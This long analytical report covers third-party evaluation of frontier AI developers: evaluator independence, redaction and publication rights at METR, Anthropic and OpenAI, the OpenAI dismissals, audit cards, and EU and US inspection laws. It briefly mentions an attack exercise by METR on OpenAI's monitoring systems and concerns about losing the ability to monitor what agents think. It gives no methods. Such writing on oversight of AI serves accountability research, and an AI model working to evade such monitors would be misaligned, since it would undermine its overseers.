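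| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or no resources used | Uhura, a set of translated tests in six African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition in Uganda |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in a joint exercise in July 2025 |

They searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, examined 47 in detail and kept 12. They classed four as extractive collaborations, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence. In the ultrasound study, ten co-authors from African institutions were credited with collecting images, while researchers in Spain did the design, computing and analysis. The work ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of expensive hardware doesn't explain this division of labour.

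Uhura shows that a team can design a test without controlling what the test runs on. Masakhane, an African research community, translated the questions and published the results, but it reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services. OpenAI supplied some of the access as free credits, which it could have ended at any time, and several co-authors worked there. By contrast, Sunbird designed its own study and ran it on about 20 hours of high-end computing, which a foundation grant paid for. Adan and colleagues rate Sunbird's independence as high and Uhura's as partial.

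The five projects that compared models' abilities do not document any access to a company's model before its release. Their results therefore came too late to affect the decision to release it.

### The joint testing exercises

Adan and colleagues also looked at an international network of government AI institutes, because poverty might explain all of this and the network's members are mostly rich. The network published three joint testing exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The paper records what each of the ten member institutes did in each exercise, which gives 29 records because the United States missed the last one.

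Singapore and the United Kingdom took leading roles in all three exercises and ran the main tests. Kenya, the only African member, took on more work over time. In February 2025 it labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July it also built ten new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation to test AI agents on risks that matter in Kenya. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring rules. No document records Kenya running a model in any exercise.

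Canada has no recorded model runs either, so national wealth can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation, even by helping to design it, doesn't by itself give participants authority over it.

How well the records support this depends on what counts as running a test. In six records, an institute that didn't lead the exercise contributed something new to the design, and in four of those it also ran models, which doesn't look rare. But the paper counts an institute's own variation of a test as a design contribution, so some institutes qualify as designers because they ran something. If we count only new tasks and benchmarks, three records remain, and the contributor ran models in one. Whenever a contributor ran models, the paper classes the runs as the institute's own tests, while the lead institutes ran the main ones. The pattern is fairly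 clear for the main tests, but there are too few records to say how often contributors get to run any tests.

The records also contain less information than the figure of 29 suggests. The report on the first exercise names only its three leads, so seven institutes have no recorded role. The published reports may also describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this, and stress that documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models or agreed to specialise in something else. They plan interviews, which could answer that question.

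Adan and colleagues also concede that part of the link between resources and independence comes from their definitions. An evaluator counts as fully independent only if it can run and repeat its tests, so a team without its own resources can't score highly. The link also depends on how they code free credits. They say they treat credits from a provider as partial control over resources, and they do so for Lelapa AI, a South African company that used Microsoft's. But they code Uhura and two other projects that used such credits as having no control. There may be a good reason, since these projects also relied on companies' models or on partners to run the tests. If all three counted as having partial control, though, they would move to constrained independence, and the only remaining cases of control over design but not resources would be two reviews that never ran a model.

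Adan and colleagues make a suggestive but weak point about scoring. In July 2025, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice this, they observe, had the least control over the scoring. But automated scorers tend to struggle with languages that have little training data, whoever runs them. In the February exercise, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan had co-led the multilingual tests.

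These weaknesses matter less for the distinction itself, which is also useful in rich countries. METR has its own funding and chooses its own methods, but its work at Anthropic depends on model access that Anthropic controls. Under the PAAI scheme, that work probably counts as dependent innovation, the same category as Uhura.

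## What may inspectors publish?

An evaluator who finds a flaw usually tells the developer, who may fix it without telling anyone else. That protects the product's users. But a hospital choosing between two models, a regulator, or a rival company deciding whether it can risk slowing down can't act on a finding that only the developer has read. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators partly to reassure such rivals. Even an evaluator with full access is no use to any of these groups if it may not publish what it finds.

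Publication terms also affect how far readers can trust published reports. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find serious problems in four, but the developers block three of those four reports. The public then sees seven reports, one of them unfavourable, and would put the rate of serious problems at 14% instead of 40%, even if all seven reports were accurate.

A developer with an approval right can stop a whole report. A redaction right lets it remove particular information, and how much it can remove depends on how the contract defines that information. If the developer may cut anything "confidential", and the contract defines that as everything not already public, it can cut any new fact the evaluator has found. A right to comment on a draft is much weaker, because the evaluator still decides what to publish.

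The main arrangements of 2026 differ on all these points. Anthropic alone has three tiers of outside evaluator, with METR in the third.

| Arrangement | Access | Who approves publication | What the developer may redact | Can the evaluator contest a redaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February–March 2026 | Best internal models, reasoning traces, non-public information | METR approves the public report; each company approves the use of its own non-public information | Any non-public information about the company | METR could object in private, and flagged cuts it thought highly relevant |
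| METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research, August–October 2026 | Extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | METR controls its conclusions | Any non-public information | METR could disclose that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on them |
| Anthropic, tier one | Narrow investigations | Anthropic | Approval covers the whole report | None reported |
| Anthropic, tier two | More information | The evaluator | Limited information | Yes, in public |
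| Anthropic, tier three | Close to an employee's | The evaluator | Narrowly defined information | Yes, in public, without revealing what Anthropic cut |
| OpenAI's stated practice, October 2026 | Varies by agreement | OpenAI says it does not seek approval of the full text | Confidential information | The evaluator can disclose whether OpenAI made major cuts |

### A pilot with four companies

In May 2026, after a pilot exercise, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR assessed whole companies over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, so the work didn't depend on model release dates.

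METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent all four a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This gave METR more independence than some earlier arrangements, which had required it to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

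The companies still had considerable power, because any of them could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. This may have helped persuade four competitors to try something with no template. It also brings back the selection problem, because a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn. Readers of such a report can't know whether a fifth company did.

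The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a cut only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgement was subjective. It says no other cut mattered to its conclusions, although the companies removed some interesting supporting details without notice to readers.

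METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies affected how often it disputed redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Dropping a claim one can't defend is good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a real loss to readers. For example, comparisons would help a regulator with a small staff decide which of the four companies to visit first.

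METR stands by its conclusions but writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026. In November it listed two risk assessment exercises, one for February to March and one for August to October. The later dates match its study of Anthropic alone, so a second report on several companies doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

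### Anthropic's agreement of October 2026

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions with evaluators.

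Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies typically require this of the firms they work with. The restriction matters more for an independent evaluator than for a firm that repairs the office network, because publishing what it finds is most of an evaluator's purpose.

METR proposed its own terms on 14 October. According to NDTV, it asked developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Under the agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

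The right to object in public gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since the press could report an unjustified redaction. But if METR said that a missing passage was essential and Anthropic said that it was a trade secret, readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the passage.

The effect of redactions also depends on how narrow they turn out to be. CNA gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. METR's team mostly can't see these things, so redacting only them would remove very little from its reports. If Anthropic could also cut anything that might help a competitor, it could remove a great deal.

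The agreement meets METR's request for openness about redactions. NDTV's account doesn't mention private interviews, which would let staff speak more freely. It also doesn't mention a deadline for publication, and without one a report may come too late to affect a release.

Evaluators in the lower tiers have weaker rights. Those in tier one investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a tier-one evaluator, is reviewing the parts of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Evaluators in tier two get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Faculty, whose parent company also sells Claude, is at an early stage too, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR.

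Anthropic told Reuters that its right to approve new evaluators' reports applies while the evaluators learn how its models work and the two sides establish a working relationship. New evaluators will make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct these by commenting on a draft, and it could protect its secrets with a right to redact them. An approval right adds only the power to block a report that is accurate and reveals no secrets, and evaluators' inexperience doesn't justify that power.

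Tier one is also a trial period, and the company under inspection decides which inspectors move up a tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. SecureBio may well ignore this incentive to be lenient and write exactly what it thinks, but it would be better if the incentive didn't exist.

### The November report on Anthropic's pace

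On 5 November METR published the results of a separate study, which had begun well before the embedded team arrived. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI itself. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

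thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could see. It includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains them, computing power by area, spending on AI agents and surveys of staff. METR also held about 15 interviews, on a wide range of topics that excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive. Two of its researchers met METR frequently, and METR believes that nobody at the company knew more about measuring this kind of acceleration.

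METR was able to publish some of the evidence for its estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though METR warns that such estimates are hard to interpret. If those estimates were right, most of the extra productivity was not turning into faster progress.

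METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, it gave a central estimate of just under twice as fast, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

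METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but didn't reveal how close that estimate was to two, or that the company thought the factor might already have passed two. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

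The wording affected a judgement about safety as well as a number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator who could read the private version but had no right to publish could have shared its findings only with Anthropic, which already knew what that version contained.

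### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. It therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

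Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, and says Anthropic is still weighing the pros and cons.

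The roadmap argument is sound when the evidence concerns methods. If METR described a training technique that made every experiment twice as useful, rivals might copy it within months, and the report would then have sped up the AI progress it was meant to warn people about. Figures alone can also help a competitor, because a company that learned where Anthropic's efficiency had improved most would know where to look for its own improvements.

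The argument is much weaker when applied to the size of the speed-up, or to how sure Anthropic is of it. Anthropic's private remark that the speed-up might already exceed a factor of two doesn't reveal how it was achieved. McCandlish was defending the cuts to METR's report, not the wording of the August report, but his reasons wouldn't explain why the public version sounded more certain than the private one.

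The roadmap argument also doesn't justify keeping the evidence from people who don't build frontier models. A government institute, or a second evaluator bound by confidentiality, could read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena the report. Each additional reader adds some risk of a leak, but the risk is small if only a few people read the report and they do so on Anthropic's premises.

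A second opinion would be especially useful here, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and METR says they must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. For example, METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic's progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

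Commercial sensitivity is a normal reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't easily tell it from self-interest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. It isn't obvious what this would have led the company to hide, because investors might have been pleased to hear that progress had doubled or worried that the news would bring regulation. McCandlish's two reasons also apply to much of the same information, so nobody outside can tell which one was behind a particular cut.

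Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving a reason for each redaction. It could also promise to release the evidence after a year or two, since the details of a training method lose their commercial value once rivals catch up. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, which may fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic will choose what goes into it.

Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR the private report that revealed the shortcomings of its public one, and METR was able to disclose the difference publicly. A company mainly concerned with its image would probably have refused the study. The redactions may well be honest attempts to avoid speeding up rivals, but they leave the public with little means of checking a very important claim.

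### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator can publish something only after somebody inside the company has told them about it. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's first account, in which unnamed sources said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

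Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

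Balesni said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had been given access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

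OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also cited a significant breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described in their open letter. The company told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that they had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

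Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it can't decently publish, and the three may have left out things that reflect badly on them. Both sides may also be sincere. If OpenAI's rules were unclear about what staff could tell METR, Korbak could have thought he was doing his job while his employer thought he was leaking.

Whoever is right, OpenAI could reassure the staff who deal with evaluators by giving them written rules on what they may share and through which channel. The private interviews METR proposes would help too. Evaluators also asked for protection from retaliation in their September open letter.

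Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI hasn't done so. On 22 October METR published the results of its attack exercise on OpenAI's monitoring systems, and the November agreements gave METR further work at OpenAI.

OpenAI had already said in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. It said assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, while developers should be able to protect sensitive information. In October it told Reuters that it does not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts.

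The right to disclose a cut is less than Anthropic promised METR, because it doesn't necessarily include the right to argue against the cut. A reader who learns that OpenAI removed something important also needs to know whether the evaluator thought the removal was justified.

### Audit cards

Evaluators can at least tell readers what they didn't check. In *Audit Cards*, Leon Staufer and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators publish a structured statement of the context of their work alongside the results. It would cover who the evaluators are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the kind of access the evaluators had.

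A card for METR's November report on Anthropic might look like this.

| Item | What the card could state |
|---|---|
| Auditors | METR, a nonprofit that takes no payment for this work but accepts model access and tokens; critics point to its ties with Anthropic's staff and investors |
| Scope | The pace of progress on well-specified tasks at one company, and AI's contribution to it; not other companies, and not necessarily less well-defined work |
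| Methods | Trends in test scores, internal data, staff surveys and interviews |
| Access and resources | About 11 weeks of data; about 15 interviews, with particularly sensitive topics excluded; some information withheld |
| Integrity of the process | METR drew its own conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the most informative evidence |
| Review | Anthropic's researchers gave feedback; the public cannot check the redacted evidence |

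METR already discloses most of this, but across several documents. A card would let a journalist or a legislator find it in a minute. If every evaluator used the same headings, readers could also easily see what had been left blank, and could compare a report that took 11 weeks with one that took five days.

A useful card would list the evidence behind each conclusion and mark what readers can't see, whether or not anybody redacted it. Counting redactions wouldn't be enough, because a report can rely on evidence that it leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, noted no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research skill.

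Evaluators would also need the right to publish the card without the developer's approval. Under a silent exit option like the one in METR's pilot, a company that didn't like the card's contents could block publication by leaving.

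## What inspection does the law require?

Any of the four companies in METR's pilot could have withdrawn without giving a reason, because no law required them to take part. By late 2026 the European Union and Illinois had removed that choice for at least some frontier developers. The European Commission can order a company to open its model for evaluation, and from 2028 the largest developers in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York make developers publish and report a good deal about safety, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state requires an independent audit.

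A law on inspection must specify which developers it covers, who inspects them, what the inspectors may see, who reads the result, and what happens if the result is bad. The American laws are weakest on the last two points.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the company that provides such a model to evaluate it, attack it in tests, and reduce the risks it finds. The article doesn't require the company to use outsiders for any of this.

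The Code of Practice of July 2025 comes closer to requiring an inspection. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined that summer. Companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this another way. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model that has already been assessed or was on the market before the Code. It can also skip them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

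The second exception is reasonable because so few people can do this work. But a company could also find nobody because it offered too little time or access. The Code's standard is "appropriate" access, information and time, which is undefined. Charnock and colleagues match this standard to their Access Levels. The company must send the EU's AI Office any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain which exception applied.

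The Code also contains a limited safe harbour. After release, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable versions and promise not to retaliate against those who follow certain conditions, such as leaving users' confidential data alone. A signatory normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. That is a much stronger right than Anthropic gives its tier-one evaluators. Signatories still decide which applicants get free access, but they must publish their criteria.

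Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to act without the company's agreement. Article 92 lets the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this for it, who must have no ties to any AI provider. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording seems broad enough to cover weights and activations, from which an evaluator would learn much more than from the code. But it doesn't mention them, so a company might contest a request for them.

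If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access can itself lead to a fine.

These are strong powers, but the Act doesn't provide for routine inspections. The AI Office may open an evaluation only to check whether a company complies when the documents it has requested don't show this, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Act also protects trade secrets and doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds.

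### Publication without inspection in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report that states, among other things, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but they can comply without using any.

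Developers send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, and they report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, and that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, but no inspector checks its statements. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

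New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, is very similar to California's law. It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations but lacks California's whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law firm Akerman says neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

A bill in the New York State Senate, S. 10373, would provide for assessments of developers by third-party verifiers. A verifier would get the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, everything it submits to the state, and any other materials reasonably necessary for the assessment. The verifier's payment could not depend on its findings. Until 2029, developers could choose their own verifier, within limits.

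### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois copied most of this and added an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. It was the first American law to require an audit of a frontier developer, though New York City already required bias audits of some hiring software.

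A large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses the auditor, subject to rules on competence and conflicts of interest. The auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules.

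The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this "relatively modest" because the auditor doesn't judge what the model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate. If a developer promises in its framework to test for biological risk before each release, the auditor would check that it ran the test, but not whether the test was any good. If the developer promises only "appropriate testing", almost any test would comply. The centre therefore argues that the audit can serve its purpose only if developers write concrete frameworks. It also defends the narrow scope, because experts don't agree on how to measure safety and an auditor would have little to judge a model against.

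The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. This could matter more than checking whether the company kept each promise, because a safety team offers little protection if the chief executive can easily overrule it. However, DLA Piper notes that the Act doesn't otherwise define "internal controls", so much will depend on how auditors interpret the term.

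The audit also leaves out most everyday harm. The law's frameworks concern catastrophic risk, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the threshold for casualties at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Harm to a single user, such as self-harm encouraged by a chatbot, falls below that threshold.

The rules for sharing the report are the weakest part. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It then sends the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and publishes a redacted copy with a summary. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to read the unredacted report, although the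 developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a stronger rule. Developers would have had to give the Attorney General the unredacted audit report on request, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Illinois could add the same rule without exposing anything to competitors, because the public copy would stay redacted. Currently, the developer decides how much of its audit the Illinois Attorney General reads. The Attorney General might still obtain the rest in a lawsuit, but would first need to suspect that something was missing.

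A bad report doesn't stop a company from releasing its model. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for a repeat. According to Wilson Sonsini, nobody else can sue under it. Akerman loosely compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to judge them. Business customers may read these audits closely, and losing a large contract could cost a developer more than the fine.

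### California's approved auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 1 January 2029 only those on it may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". According to the bill's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who only tests whether a model can help make a weapon therefore seems not to need to register.

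Registered auditors may charge a reasonable fee, but they may not have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. If Faculty wanted to do a covered audit of Anthropic, it would have to explain why Accenture's sales of Claude don't disqualify it. Auditors also may not review their own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the audited company in the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. This is much weaker, because an auditor who hopes for a job can wait until the audit ends.

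The auditor's report must describe any gaps in the evidence or access, much as an audit card would. But the auditor gives it to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case for enforcement.

SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO). By January 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for designating auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and the procedures for suspending them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary. IVOs must send the agency and the Legislature yearly reports on their methods and on relevant changes to their funding or governance, but the law doesn't require them to report what they found at any particular company.

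### The legal shield that SB 813 lost

According to the digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under an early version of the bill the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify models as safe. If a certified model injured someone who then sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person would have had to rebut that presumption with evidence, much of which might be inside the company.

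The signed law contains no such presumption. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, although its summary still describes an abandoned draft. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit conducted under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also doesn't make anyone liable solely for failing to meet such a standard.

A developer will probably cite its audit as evidence of care. But the clause doesn't specify how much weight the audit deserves or which side it helps, so judges will have to decide. If the auditor warned of a flaw and the developer didn't fix it, the audit report could become the injured person's best evidence.

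The presumption would have given developers good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, because certification would have brought legal protection. Now that it has been dropped, developers have little reason to volunteer for an audit that may be used against them. California will have a list of approved auditors before it has required any frontier developer to use them.

### The White House accord and the federal proposals

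The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers the whole country, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but that person couldn't use it to make a company admit an auditor. A signatory that kept advertising an independent auditor it didn't have might still face a claim under ordinary consumer law, which forbids deceptive statements.

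Congress could make the promise a legal requirement. According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill that was still a discussion draft in July 2026, would have the federal government license IVOs and require large frontier developers to hire them for audits. Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is pending. Virginia has enacted a law requiring state officials to study whether an IVO system would work.

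### Three ways to organise inspection

Lawmakers mostly choose among three approaches. A regulator can send in its own inspectors, as under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The government can license private auditors, as it would under the Great American AI Act, and California has built part of such a system. The law can also let each developer hire its own auditors, as Illinois does, with rules on their independence.

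A regulator's own inspectors don't depend on the developer for business, and they can pass what they find straight to someone with the power to act. They can also see several companies' secrets without selling advice to any of them. But a government has to recruit people whom AI companies pay far more, and it has to be willing to use its powers. Government supervision can fail, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not pushed it hard enough to fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, and better access would not have done much to resolve them.

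Licensing lets private firms pay for scarce skills while the state supervises a few dozen auditors instead of every model. The state can also remove a bad auditor from the whole market. But a licence is little guide to how thoroughly its holder will inspect. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German firm that public authorities had approved to certify medical devices, checked PIP's quality system on visits announced in advance, and PIP hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers like TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read the company's business records, unless they had evidence of a problem. California's definition of a covered audit also concentrates on controls and processes, so the state's detailed standards will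 need to specify when an auditor must examine the model itself.

Letting developers hire their own auditors is the quickest design to set up. The developer can pick people it trusts with its secrets, and the state needs very few experts. Even a friendly auditor may find mistakes that the company wants to correct. But an auditor that wants to be hired again may be too lenient. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that were badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so American accounting combines the second design with the third.

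### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Regulators can delegate further by letting a company's own employees inspect for them. American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to do this. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing selected and managed a group of its own staff who checked designs for the FAA.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate. The engineers who know an aircraft best usually work for its maker. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Flying also became very safe over decades when the FAA relied on delegation.

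The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made it much more powerful and allowed it to act at low speeds, so a single false reading could force the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

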